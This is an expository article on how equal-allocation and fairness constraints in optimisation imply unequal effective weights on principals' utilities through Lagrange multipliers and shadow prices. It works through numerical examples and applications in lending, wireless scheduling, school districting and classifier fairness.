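# Equal-allocation constraints and the weights they imply for each principal

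## What are constraints, shadow prices and weights?

Constrained optimisation is the mathematics of finding the best choice among those that meet stated conditions. Economists use it to study how to divide scarce things among people, and engineers use it to build systems that divide them. An equal-allocation constraint is a condition that requires some form of equality, for example that everyone must get the same share or end up equally well off.

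Under certain mathematical conditions, a system that obeys an equality rule makes the same choices as a system that has no such rule but gives some people's benefits more weight than others'. A quantity called the rule's shadow price determines how much more. This affects the common claim that a system bound by an equality rule shows equal concern for everyone it serves, meaning that it gives each person's interests the same standing in its decisions. Whether the claim is true depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what equal concern requires, which philosophers dispute.

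### Principals, utilities and the feasible set

A principal is a person or group that a system makes decisions for. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the word for individuals, companies or states that jointly obtain an agent to act for them. The agent can be anything that follows a policy, such as a robot or a corporation.

Utility is a number that measures how well a principal fares. Economists use the word this way when they rank outcomes for a whole group, but when they model a person's behaviour, her utility only represents her preferences. One thing then has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it, whether or not it is better for her. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks the confusion between the two meanings is bad enough that philosophers should stop using the word for a person's good at all. Adding up utilities to judge how well a group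 fares requires the wellbeing meaning and a common unit, so that a gain of 1 is the same size for every principal.

Suppose a system has one hour of some service to divide between two principals, A and B. A's utility from x hours is 3√x, and B's utility from y hours is √y. The square roots mean that each extra minute helps a principal less than the minute before. The 3 means that A gets three times as much utility as B from the same amount of time. For example, a quarter of an hour gives A a utility of 1.5 and B a utility of 0.5.

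The feasible set contains every choice open to the system. Here it consists of all the ways to hand out no more than an hour, and since leftover time helps nobody, the interesting ones satisfy x + y = 1. An objective is the quantity that the system maximises. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the general problem as

maximise W(U(d)), subject to d ∈ S

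where d lists what each principal receives, U turns that list into utilities, W is the objective that scores the utilities, and S is the feasible set. In their main example a bank decides on mortgage applications. The list d holds the loan amounts, no applicant can get more than the amount requested, and the bank's budget and its tolerance for risk limit the loans as a whole.

The simplest objective for A and B is a weighted sum of their utilities,

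W = w_A · 3√x + w_B · √y

in which w_A and w_B are the base weights, the numbers that a designer writes into the objective before adding any rule about fairness. Equal base weights (w_A = w_B = 1) make the objective the plain total of the two utilities.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. For A and B the frontier has a simple formula. A's share is (u_A/3)² and B's share is u_B², where u_A and u_B are their utilities, and the shares add up to one hour, so

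(u_A/3)² + u_B² = 1.

This is a quarter of an ellipse. It runs from the point where A has everything (utilities 3 and 0) to the point where B has everything (0 and 1). Some divisions along it:

| A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.85 | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
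| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five rows are Pareto efficient, so requiring efficiency rules out only divisions that waste time. The weights determine which of the remaining divisions is chosen. If both weights are positive, the division with the highest weighted sum lies on the Pareto frontier, because any change that helped one principal without hurting the other would raise the sum.

### Constraints and their prices

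A constraint is a condition that every permitted choice must meet. Many constraints have the form g(x) = b, where g measures how much of something a choice uses and b is the amount available. In the example, the constraint is x + y = 1, and b is one hour.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the condition with a charge. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* defines the Lagrangian as the objective plus a term for the constraint, L = f(x) + λ(b − g(x)). For A and B, with equal base weights, that gives

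L = 3√x + √y + λ(1 − x − y).

The number λ is the multiplier. The system may now hand out any amount of time, but each hour it hands out lowers the score by λ units. The appendix compares λ to a knob. Each setting leads to a different best choice, and the knob is turned until the best choice happens to satisfy the constraint.

The best choice at a given λ gives each principal more time until their marginal utility, the rate at which their utility rises with extra time, falls to the price λ. A's marginal utility is 3/(2√x), and B's is 1/(2√y). Setting both equal to λ gives x = 9/(4λ²) and y = 1/(4λ²), which add up to 2.5/λ² hours. The system would allocate 2.5 hours at λ = 1, far more than the one hour it has, and only 37.5 minutes at λ = 2. It allocates exactly one hour when λ = √2.5, or about 1.58, which gives A 0.9 of the hour and B 0.1.

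The division 0.9 and 0.1 also solves the original problem, even though the system was free to break the constraint. For any division that uses exactly one hour, the charge term is zero, so the Lagrangian equals the total utility. The division 0.9 and 0.1 has the highest Lagrangian of all divisions, including those that use more or less than an hour, so it must also have the highest total utility among those that use exactly one hour. The appendix calls this the Lagrangian Sufficiency Theorem and notes that for some problems no setting of the knob works.

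The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the best attainable total rises as the constraint is loosened. With b hours instead of one, the best total is √(10b), which is 3.1623 for 60 minutes and 3.1885 for 61. The extra minute adds 0.0262, a rate of about 1.57 per hour, and the rate approaches λ, about 1.58, as the extra time shrinks. This rate, the gain in the best attainable objective per unit of loosening, is called the constraint's shadow price.

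The university course notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove the general result for problems in which the best choice and the multiplier change smoothly with b. When b grows slightly, there is more to hand out, and the system rearranges who gets what. To a first approximation, the rearrangement contributes nothing, because the Lagrangian is flat at the optimum. This leaves only the direct effect of the extra amount, which is λ per unit. In the notes' example, a firm makes several goods from several raw materials, and the shadow price of a material is the most the firm would pay for one more unit of it. If the firm already has more of a material than it can use, that material's shadow price is zero.

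The idea comes from production planning. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a booklet on the subject in 1939, but Western economists did not learn of it until the late 1950s or early 1960s, after they had redeveloped much of the theory. Kantorovich (1975), in *Mathematics in Economics*, recalled that he first called these numbers "resolving multipliers" because he used them only to find the optimum, as one uses Lagrange multipliers. He saw their economic meaning soon afterwards. Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with him, called them "shadow prices".

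In *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) credited the 1939 booklet with a further interpretation of the multipliers, besides the price of one more unit. They also give rates of substitution, meaning how much of one input makes up for the loss of a unit of another. This interpretation may be more useful for questions of fairness. A rule that A and B must end up with equal utility is a constraint, like the one-hour limit, and its shadow price is the total utility the system would gain per unit of permitted inequality. Because that price relates utility to utility, it can act as a correction to the base weights.

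### Equal weights, unequal shares

With equal base weights and no fairness rule, A gets 54 minutes and B gets 6. A's utility is 2.85 and B's is 0.32. The total is √10, or about 3.16, the highest possible for any division of the hour.

A gets the larger share because A gains more from extra time, not because the objective favours A by name. With half an hour each, A would gain from extra time at a rate of 2.12 per hour and B at a rate of 0.71. Moving time from B to A would raise the total until the two rates met at 1.58, which is the shadow price of the hour. A designer could shift the division towards B by changing the weights. If B's utility counted double, the best division would be about 0.69 hours for A and 0.31 for B.

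The square roots make the arithmetic easy, but the pattern does not depend on them. Hooker, in *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice*, studies the division of a fixed stock of wealth among any number of people when a share x for person i produces utility cᵢxᵖ. The number cᵢ says how productive the person is, and p says how quickly the returns to extra wealth fall off. For p between 0 and 1, the division with the highest total gives person i the share

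xᵢ = cᵢ^(1/(1−p)) / Σⱼ cⱼ^(1/(1−p)).

With c = 3 for A, c = 1 for B and p = 1/2, the shares are 9/10 and 1/10, as before. As p rises to 1, so that returns no longer diminish, A's share rises to the whole hour. As p falls towards 0, the shares approach 3 to 1, the ratio of the productivities, so no value of p in this range gives B more than a quarter of the hour. Equal shares maximise the total only if A and B are equally productive. Hooker also measures the loss when they are not, by comparing the total under equal shares with the highest possible total. In the example with p = 1/2, these are 2.83 and 3.16, a loss of about a tenth.

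The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the moral difficulty in such results well known. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility as a "pleasure-wizard" from any level of income. A utilitarian would give the pleasure-wizard more income, because that maximizes the sum of their utilities. The disabled person is then worse off in two ways, getting less utility from the same income and also having less income. Sen does not specify the utility functions, but if both were proportional to the square root of income, the pleasure-wizard would get four times as much income as the disabled person.

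The difficulty arises when the same person has less utility overall and less to gain from the next unit of resources, as B does at an equal division of the hour. Sen does not assume that people who are badly off always gain less from extra resources. Some gain more, and a utilitarian would then favour them.

Utilitarians reply that the division of 54 minutes and 6 does treat A and B equally. A unit of utility counts the same whoever has it, and at that division a little more time would do as much for B as for A. The philosopher Richard Hare held that giving equal weight to the equal interests of all parties leads to utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi went further and argued that other views discriminate unfairly between one person's needs and another's equally urgent ones. Sen accepts that utilitarianism provides a kind of equality, that of marginal utilities, but denies that this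 captures everything that equal treatment of people's interests could mean.

The disagreement would not be visible if B's utility were also 3√y. Equal weights would then give A and B half an hour each and the same utility of 2.12, which would satisfy every test of equality. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", since the outcome is equal only because the principals happen to have identical utility functions.

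When principals differ, equal base weights can produce unequal shares. Here they give A nine times as much of the hour as B. Someone who finds that unacceptable can keep the base weights and add a rule that A and B must end up with the same utility. B then gets 54 minutes and A gets 6, and each has a utility of 0.95. A system without the rule would choose the same division if it weighted B's utility more heavily than A's, so the rule implies unequal weights. Equal concern could mean equal weights, equal shares or equal utilities, but in this example no division of the hour satisfies more than one of these.

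## How does an equality rule turn into unequal weights?

The equal-utility rule for A and B, u_A − u_B = 0, enters the Lagrangian as a charge, just as the one-hour limit did. The base weights stay equal. The system may now create a gap between A and B, but each unit by which A's utility exceeds B's lowers the score by μ, the rule's multiplier, and each unit in B's favour raises it by μ:

L = u_A + u_B − μ(u_A − u_B).

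The one-hour limit stays in force as part of the feasible set. Collecting the terms for each principal gives

L = (1 − μ)u_A + (1 + μ)u_B.

This is a weighted sum of utilities with no equality rule. The effective weights, 1 − μ and 1 + μ, are the amounts that one more unit of each principal's utility adds to the sum once the charge has replaced the rule. The rule subtracts μ from one weight and adds it to the other, so the two still sum to 2.

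### Solving the equal-utility case

Equal utilities require 3√x = √y, so B gets 0.9 of the hour and A gets only 0.1. The rule lowers total utility from 3.16 to 1.90.

At this division A's marginal utility is 4.74 per hour and B's is 0.53, a ratio of nine to one. A system that maximises a weighted sum stops moving time between A and B when their weighted marginal utilities are equal. It will therefore stop here only if B's weight is nine times A's:

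1 + μ = 9(1 − μ), so μ = 0.8.

The effective weights are 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B. A system with these weights and no equality rule would also give A 6 minutes and B 54.

The weights describe the trades that the rule forbids. Moving one minute from B to A would raise A's utility by 0.076 and lower B's by 0.009. A system that counted both utilities equally would make that trade. The rule blocks it, and weighting B nine times as heavily as A would also block it.

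Allowing a small gap is a way to check the multiplier. If A's utility may exceed B's by g, the frontier formula gives a best total of

0.8g + 0.6√(10 − g²).

With no gap, the combined total for A and B is 1.897. With a gap of 0.1, it is 1.976, because A gains 0.090 and B loses only 0.011. The increase of 0.079 is a rate of 0.79 per unit of gap, and this rate approaches 0.8 as the gap shrinks. The rate falls as the permitted gap widens, reaching zero at a gap of 2.53. The system would choose that gap without a rule, so loosening the rule further does not increase the total.

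The formula also shows why the reweighted system makes the same choice. Subtracting the penalty of 0.8 per unit of gap in A's favour leaves 0.6√(10 − g²), which is largest when g is zero, so the system does best with no inequality.

In this example, the base weights affect the adjustments but not the ratio of the effective weights. With base weights of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, the multiplier would have been 0.3 and the effective weights again 0.2 and 1.8. With base weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the multiplier would have been zero, because the system would equalise the utilities even without the equality rule.

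### The theorem for any number of principals

With n principals, the rule says that each utility must equal the average utility ū. Each principal i has a multiplier μᵢ, and the Lagrangian is

L = Σuᵢ − Σμᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

Each uᵢ appears directly and also as 1/n of the average. Collecting terms gives it the weight

wᵢ = 1 + aᵢ, where aᵢ = μ̄ − μᵢ

and μ̄ is the average of the multipliers. Differences from an average always sum to zero, so the adjustments aᵢ do too, and the weights still average 1.

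The exact result concerns the set U of all lists of utilities (u₁, …, uₙ) that the system can bring about. U must be convex, which means that any mixture of two lists in U is also in U, and at least one list with equal utilities must lie in the relative interior of U, that is, not on its edge. If u* has the highest total of all the equal-utility lists in U, then there are adjustments a₁, …, aₙ, summing to zero, such that u* also maximises Σ(1 + aᵢ)uᵢ over the whole of U.

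This is a special case of a general theorem in Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization*. The requirement about the interior is a form of Slater's condition, which guarantees that suitable multipliers exist. In the example, the list that gives A and B a utility of 0.5 each satisfies it because most of the hour is left unused. The general theorem also requires equality constraints to be linear. The rule u_A = u_B is linear in utilities but not in hours, where it becomes 3√x = √y, so the special case is stated for lists of utilities.

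Some non-convex problems have no suitable weights. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a common case in which convexity holds. In this case, the set of possible choices is closed, bounded and convex, each principal's utility has constant or diminishing returns, and the system is allowed to provide less utility than it could.

The converse needs neither condition, for the same reason as with the one-hour limit. The adjustments cancel on any list with equal utilities, so if such a list maximises the reweighted sum, it also has the highest total among equal lists. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* makes the same point for any objective over any set.

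The theorem shows that the constrained choice is one of the reweighted system's best choices, but there may be others. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), which treats a fairness-constrained classifier as a linear problem, notes that duality guarantees agreement between the objectives. The choices can still differ when there are ties. Suppose returns did not diminish, so A's utility was 3x and B's was y. Equal utilities would require a quarter of the hour for A and three quarters for B, and the effective weights would be 0.5 and 1.5. With those weights, every division of the full hour scores 1.5, so the weights do not select the equal division. In the square-root example the frontier is curved, so there is no tie.

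Machine learning researchers use the same algebra with error rates in place of utilities. *FairGrad* (2022), a method for training classifiers under group fairness rules, rewrites the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers as a weighted sum of the groups' error rates. It starts with the same weight on every example, then raises the weights of examples from disadvantaged groups and lowers those of examples from advantaged groups, sometimes below zero.

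### Rules about amounts

A designer might instead require that A and B get equal time. This rule constrains what the principals receive rather than how well they fare, so its multiplier has different units. The multiplier for equal utilities is in units of utility per unit of utility, so it can be added to a weight. The multiplier for equal time is in utility per hour, so it cannot be added to a weight, but it can be used to value time in units of utility.

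Write φ for this multiplier and λ for the shadow price of the hour. The Lagrangian is

L = 3√x + √y − φ(x − y) + λ(1 − x − y).

Both utilities keep a weight of 1. The rule instead changes the value that each principal's marginal utility must equal, which is now λ + φ for A and λ − φ for B. At half an hour each, the marginal utilities are 2.12 and 0.71, so λ = 1.41 and φ = 0.71. The rule thus acts as a penalty of 0.71 per hour on A's time and a bonus of 0.71 per hour on B's.

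Utility weights can support the same division. Since A's marginal utility at half an hour is three times B's, the weights must be in the ratio 1 to 3, or 0.5 and 1.5 if they sum to 2. An equal-time rule can therefore be described as counting A's and B's utility equally but charging them different prices, or as charging them the same price but counting B's utility three times as much as A's. The choices alone cannot settle which description is right. The multiplier gives the prices directly, while deriving the weights takes a further step.

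The fee and bonus could also be actual payments. Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2008), in *Fair welfare maximization*, point out that a planner who knows everyone's utility function can achieve a fair division either by handing out quantities or by taxing and subsidising individuals at different rates, set by their marginal utilities. If A had to pay 2.12 per hour and B 0.71, each would choose to buy half an hour.

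Wireless networks use both kinds of rule. Zhang (2011), in *Resource Management in QoS-Aware Wireless Cellular Networks*, studies a base station that decides many times a second which users get which radio channels. The quality of each user's connection varies constantly, and the aim is to maximize the total data sent. If each user must get a minimum share of the time, the best policy adds a fixed offset to each user's currently achievable data rate, then picks the assignment with the highest total score. If each user must instead get a minimum share of the total data, the best policy multiplies the rate by a factor. When the minimum shares are equal and add up to the whole, this factor is 1 plus an adjustment, and the adjustments sum to zero, as in the derivation above.

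When a user's connection drops to nothing, multiplying its rate by a factor still gives zero, so a factor cannot win that user a slot. Adding an offset to the rate can, because under a rule about time a useless slot counts as much as a good one.

In Zhang's simulations with 64 users, a policy with no fairness rule carried about twice as much data as taking turns. The policy with equal time shares carried about 46% more than taking turns, and the policy with equal data shares about 32% more. Equalizing results therefore lowered the total more than equalizing time did, as it does for A and B, whose total is 2.83 with equal time and 1.90 with equal utility.

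Additive terms can be more complicated than one fee per person. *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu, 2025) studies how to divide a region among facilities, such as schools, to minimise average travel cost. Every facility must serve the region's overall mix of demographic groups, and a person's assignment may depend only on where they live. In the ordinary problem, where each facility has a fixed number of places, each facility has a single offset that makes it count as nearer or farther than it is. The fairness rule gives each facility a separate offset for every group. At each location, the algorithm averages these offsets, weighted by each group's share of the local population.

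Suppose two groups each make up half of the region's population, and one school has offsets of +2 km for the first group and −2 km for the second. In a neighbourhood where three quarters of the residents belong to the first group, the average offset is +1 km, so the algorithm treats the school as 1 km closer than it is. Where three quarters belong to the second group, it treats the school as 1 km farther away. When the planner can also choose how many people each facility serves, each facility's offsets average to zero over the region's population, which is the same cancellation as for A and B.

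The objective still adds up everyone's distance equally, so the offsets do not make one group's travel count for more than another's. In a case study of 78 school district offices in Los Angeles County, the median distance rose under the rule for all seven groups, including those it might be meant to help. For Black residents, it rose from 2,154 to 3,439 metres.

### Floors and maximin

A floor requires each principal's utility to be at least some level Cᵢ. Its Lagrangian is Σuᵢ + Σμᵢ(uᵢ − Cᵢ), so principal i has weight 1 + μᵢ. The multipliers cannot be negative, because lowering a floor never reduces the best attainable total. So a floor can raise a weight above 1 but cannot lower one below 1. If a principal ends up above the floor, that principal's multiplier is zero and the weight stays at 1, a property Boyd and Vandenberghe call complementary slackness. Zhang's policy for minimum data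 rates has the same form. Its factors are all at least 1, and only users who get exactly their minimum can have a factor above 1.

Suppose that A and B must each have a utility of at least 0.6. A's utility is already far above that, so only B's minimum affects the division. The best division gives B 0.36 of the hour and A 0.64, with utilities of 0.6 and 2.4. A's weight stays at 1 and B's rises to 2.25.

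A floor of 0.95 for B alone leads to practically the same division as the equal-utility rule. The floor leaves A's weight at 1 but raises B's to 9, so A's utility counts for less relative to B's. Under the equal-utility rule the weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The ratio is nine to one in both cases, and only the ratio affects the choice. The multiplier is 8 for the floor and 0.8 for the equal-utility rule because the first measures the value of lowering the floor and the second measures the value of allowing a wider gap.

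Maximin is the rule of making the worst-off principal as well off as possible. It changes the objective instead of adding a condition to the total, but it can also be written with floors. The system maximises a level t, subject to every utility being at least t:

L = t + Σμᵢ(uᵢ − t) = (1 − Σμᵢ)t + Σμᵢuᵢ.

The level t can take any value, so if the multipliers did not sum to 1, moving t one way or the other could increase L without limit. They must therefore sum to 1, which removes t and leaves a sum of utilities weighted by the multipliers. By complementary slackness, anyone above the minimum has a weight of zero, so all the weight falls on the worst off.

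In the example, maximin chooses equal utilities, so A and B tie for worst off and share the weight, with 0.1 going to A and 0.9 to B. If B could not use more than a quarter of an hour, B's utility could not rise above 0.5. Once A's utility exceeded 0.5, B alone would be worst off, with a weight of 1, and A's weight would be zero.

Goel and colleagues give an example in which two people divide a unit of food. The first person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive, and the second's is half the square root. Maximising total utility gives the first person 4/5 of the food and the second 1/5. Maximin reverses these shares, and maximising a weighted total with weights of 1 to 4 gives the same split. *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (2025) derives the corresponding result for recommender systems, where a maximin rule across groups amounts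 to reweighting the groups in the ordinary accuracy objective.

### From efficient outcomes back to weights

On a convex frontier, weights exist for every efficient outcome, whether or not an equality rule produced it. If a designer picked a point on A and B's frontier by negotiation, by custom or at random, some weighted sum would be highest there. For a division that gives A a share x and B a share y, the ratio of the weights is

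w_B / w_A = 3√(y/x).

Scaled to sum to 2, the weights are:

| A's share | B's share | A's weight | B's weight | A rule that selects the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Maximise A's utility |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Maximise the total |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.38 | Maximise the total with a floor of 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Equal time |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Equal utility, or maximin |
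| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Maximise B's utility |

The usual proof is geometric, and the course notes *Lecture 15* approach it through a theorem about separating convex sets. If an outcome is efficient, no attainable outcome is better for everyone. The attainable outcomes form one convex set, and the outcomes that would be better for everyone form another. Since the two sets do not overlap, a straight line (or a plane, for three principals) can separate them, and its slope gives the weights. No weight can be negative, because the set of better outcomes extends without limit in every principal's favour.

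The first and last rows of the table need a weight of zero. When B has no time, the first moments of time would raise B's utility at an unlimited rate, so any positive weight on B would move some time to B. Che and colleagues describe the general case. Positive weights guarantee an efficient outcome, but some efficient outcomes do not maximise any sum with positive weights. If zero weights are allowed, every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, but so do some inefficient ones, because a principal with zero weight may go without something it could have had without making the others worse off.

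Their own theorem closes this gap by maximising in rounds. The first round may give some principals no weight. Each later round uses new weights to choose among the outcomes that tied for best in the round before, and the last round must give every principal a positive weight. On a closed convex set, an outcome is efficient if and only if some such sequence selects it.

Goel and colleagues conclude that choosing a fair allocation is essentially the same problem as choosing a welfare function, the objective that scores the utilities. For the food example, they propose a compromise that gives 9/25 to the first person and 16/25 to the second. The worse-off person gets 89% of the utility that maximin would guarantee, and the total utility is 89% of the highest possible. A weighted sum with weights of 3 and 8 on the two people would select the same division, although Goel and colleagues did not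 start from unequal weights.

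## Can a principal's weight be zero or negative?

When A and B divide an hour, the equal-utility rule lowers A's weight to 0.2, but the formula 1 − μ allows it to fall further. If μ is greater than 1, A's weight is negative, and the reweighted system counts any gain to A as a loss. This happens when some other choice would leave both A and B better off than the best choice that gives them equal utility.

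### A service that A and B share

Suppose the system now provides a single service that both principals use, such as a road, instead of dividing an hour. The system chooses the quality t, from 0 to 1. A's utility is 3t and B's is t. Raising the quality uses no resources, so without a rule the system would choose t = 1, with utilities of 3 and 1.

Equal utilities require 3t = t, which is true only when t = 0. The rule therefore leaves both principals with nothing. The Lagrangian is

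L = 3t + t − μ(3t − t) = (4 − 2μ)t.

If μ is below 2, this score rises with t, so the reweighted system would choose full quality. The smallest multiplier that allows t = 0 is 2, which gives weights of −1 for A and 3 for B. Raising the quality by 0.1 then adds 0.3 to A's utility and 0.1 to B's, but the weighted changes are −0.3 and +0.3, which cancel. Every quality therefore scores zero, and t = 0 only ties for best. With a larger multiplier, t = 0 is the only best choice. For example, μ = 3 gives weights of −2 and 4 and a score of −2t.

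In this case, the only equal outcome is at the end of the feasible range, so the interior condition from the theorem for n principals fails. Suitable multipliers still exist because the problem is linear.

The multiplier μ also shows who would gain from a looser rule. If A's utility may exceed B's by a small gap g, the total rises by about μg. The two changes add up to μg and differ by g, so A's utility changes by (μ + 1)g/2 and B's by (μ − 1)g/2. For the divided hour, where μ = 0.8, A would gain 0.9 per unit of gap and B would lose 0.1. For the shared service, where μ = 2, A would gain 1.5 and B 0.5. B gains from the inequality exactly when μ is above 1, which is also when A's weight is negative.

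### The general condition

The same holds for any number of principals. Let U be a convex set of attainable utility lists, and let u* be the best equal list in U, supported by some set of effective weights. Every set of weights that supports u* includes a negative weight if and only if some list in U is better than u* for everyone.

Suppose first that a list v gives every principal more utility than u* does. Then at least one weight must be negative. The weights average 1, so at least one is positive, and if none were negative, moving from u* to v would raise the weighted sum. That is impossible because u* maximises that sum.

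Now suppose no list in U is better than u* for everyone. The separating-plane argument for efficient outcomes then gives nonnegative weights, not all zero, for which u* is best. Scaling them to average 1 gives effective weights of the form 1 + aᵢ.

A weight of zero arises when only some principals could gain. Suppose the system could spoil the service for A alone. It would then choose t = 1 and cut A's utility from 3 to 1, for a total of 2. The effective weights are 0 for A and 2 for B. A could gain 2 more units without B losing anything, but the reweighted system is indifferent to that gain because A's weight is zero. A's weight cannot be negative at this outcome, because the system could then raise its score by spoiling A's service further.

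### Floors, ceilings and maximin

An equality rule sets both a floor and a ceiling on each principal's utility relative to the others. Only the ceiling can make a weight negative, because it lowers the weight by its multiplier, while a floor can only raise a weight. If A's utility could not exceed 1.5, the system would have to choose t = 0.5, and the weights would be −1/3 for A and 1 for B. A floor of 0.5 for B would change nothing, since B gets 1 at full quality.

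When multipliers exist, a total maximised subject to floors is also always Pareto efficient, because every weight is at least 1.

Maximin chooses t = 1. B is worse off than A at any quality above zero, so B has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0. Maximin and the equal-utility rule choose the same division in the divided hour but opposite extremes in the shared service.

### Which problems have the shape of the shared service

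Research on prediction algorithms that serve two groups offers a test. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, call an algorithm's inputs group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that is best for it, and group-skewed otherwise. The divided hour is balanced, because A comes out ahead in the division that is best for A, and B in the division that is best for B. The two are equal somewhere on the frontier between those points. The shared service is skewed, because t = 1 is best for both and A is ahead there.

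With skewed inputs, an algorithm can equalise the groups' errors only by leaving the Pareto frontier and raising both errors to shrink the gap between them. Liang and colleagues conclude that a wish for smaller gaps can sometimes justify such a policy when inputs are skewed, but never when they are balanced. Skew may arise when the same data are more accurate for one group, for example if hospitals keep better records on high-income patients.

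If the algorithm can also use group membership, it can set the two groups' errors separately. The best equal outcome then leaves the worse-off group at its lowest achievable error and raises the other group's error to match. The other group therefore has zero weight, as A does when the service is spoiled for A alone.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a single linear model that makes predictions for two groups. This problem is balanced under mild conditions, which hold, for instance, when outcomes are equally noisy in both groups. Weights between 0 and 1 then trace the whole frontier. If one group's outcomes are sufficiently noisier, the problem may not be balanced, because even the best model for that group may leave it with the larger error.

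Practical methods can also leave the Pareto frontier. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained classifiers on three samples of American employment data, with men and women as the groups, and varied the strength of a penalty for unfairness. In all three samples, the penalised models moved well away from the frontier, so a different model could have served one group better without serving the other worse. The penalty measured individual fairness rather than the gap between men and women, so this does not directly test an equality rule.

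Their alternative has two layers. The lower layer trains a model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses, with no negative weights, and the upper layer searches for the weights that give the best fairness score. If the losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, this search can get as close as desired to any efficient model. With the utility gap as the fairness score, it would choose equal utilities for A and B in the divided hour and full quality in the shared service.

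### Negative scores in lending

Negative numbers also appear in an earlier result about lenders, but with a milder meaning. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) consider a lender who expects a profit p from each applicant. With no fairness rule, the lender approves everyone whose p is at least zero. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates in two groups. The most profitable way to comply is to lower the cut-off below zero for the group with fewer approvals, which the paper calls disadvantaged, and raise it above zero for the other.

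They compare this with a lender who has no parity rule but cares about welfare as well as profit. That lender gives each applicant a welfare score w and approves if

(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0,

where α is the importance of welfare. The two lenders make the same decisions if everyone in a group with cut-off c has the score w = −c(1 − α)/α. A cut-off above zero therefore implies a negative score.

Their corollary shows that one fixed set of scores reproduces the lender's choices for any permitted gap in approval rates. Scores are zero or positive in the disadvantaged group and zero or negative in the advantaged group, and α rises as the permitted gap shrinks. The scores are not unique. One version gives the affected members of the advantaged group −1 and varies the scores in the other group, while another gives the affected members of the disadvantaged group +1 and varies the rest.

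Rolf and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in a population that was 88% white and 12% black. They assume that a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, so an unconstrained lender would require an 80% chance of repayment. Under parity, the cut-off on profit was negative for black applicants and positive for white applicants. Only applicants near the original cut-off had nonzero scores.

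The white group is about seven times as large as the black group, so the bonus on each loan to a black applicant is about seven times the charge on each loan to a white applicant. With a charge of 0.1, for example, the bonus would be about 0.73, and the lender would require an 82% chance of repayment from white applicants and 65% from black applicants.

A negative score here does not mean that anyone could do better without making others worse off. A lender who cares only about profit starts with zero weight on borrowers' welfare. Parity's adjustments to that weight cancel out across the population, so whenever parity changes the lender's decisions, one group's score must fall below zero. A's weight starts at 1, so it must fall further to become negative. The scores are also added to profit, like the fee and bonus on time under an equal-time rule, so a white applicant who is profitable enough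 still gets a loan.

The charge can fall on the group that the rule was meant to help. In an example from Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, a bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. Each group has three equally common types of applicant, with these chances of repaying:

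| Group | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Share with loans, no rule | Share with loans, under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Protected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/7 |

Everyone values a loan equally, so the protected group is worse off to begin with. The regulator imposes equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group. Without the rule, the bank approves 6/7 of them in the majority and all of them in the protected group. Approving more of the majority would mean lending to type 3, at an expected loss of 1.25 per loan. The bank loses less by turning away a seventh of the protected group's good borrowers, which makes that group worse off and no borrower better off.

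The rule fails because the regulator's measure put the protected group ahead even though it received fewer loans. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that equalising the groups' measured welfare never harms the worse-off group if the regulator's measure and the borrowers' true utilities agree on which group that is. The bank's revenue from each group peaks at the welfare level the bank would choose without the rule and falls off on either side. The most profitable common level lies between the two peaks, so the worse-off group's welfare rises.

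The shared service has no such protection, because a single quality determines both utilities. The bank can adjust its lending to each group separately, unless a rule forbids it to use group membership. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that both groups can lose under such a rule.

### Rules that make both groups worse off

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, an early paper on welfare weights in classification, Hu and Chen (2019) treat a classifier's decisions as a way of handing out a good, such as loans. They prove that for any classifier that minimises a measure of error, some set of welfare weights would lead a planner with a fixed budget to hand out the good in the same way. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much she would gain from a little more of the good. Everyone gains from more, so every weight is positive. Yet they also show that a stricter parity rule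 can leave both groups worse off, which positive weights would seem to rule out.

The budget explains the difference, because it equals the amount the classifier hands out. If a stricter rule leads the classifier to approve fewer people, the planner's budget shrinks. The weights then describe how the planner would share the smaller budget, not whether a larger one was available.

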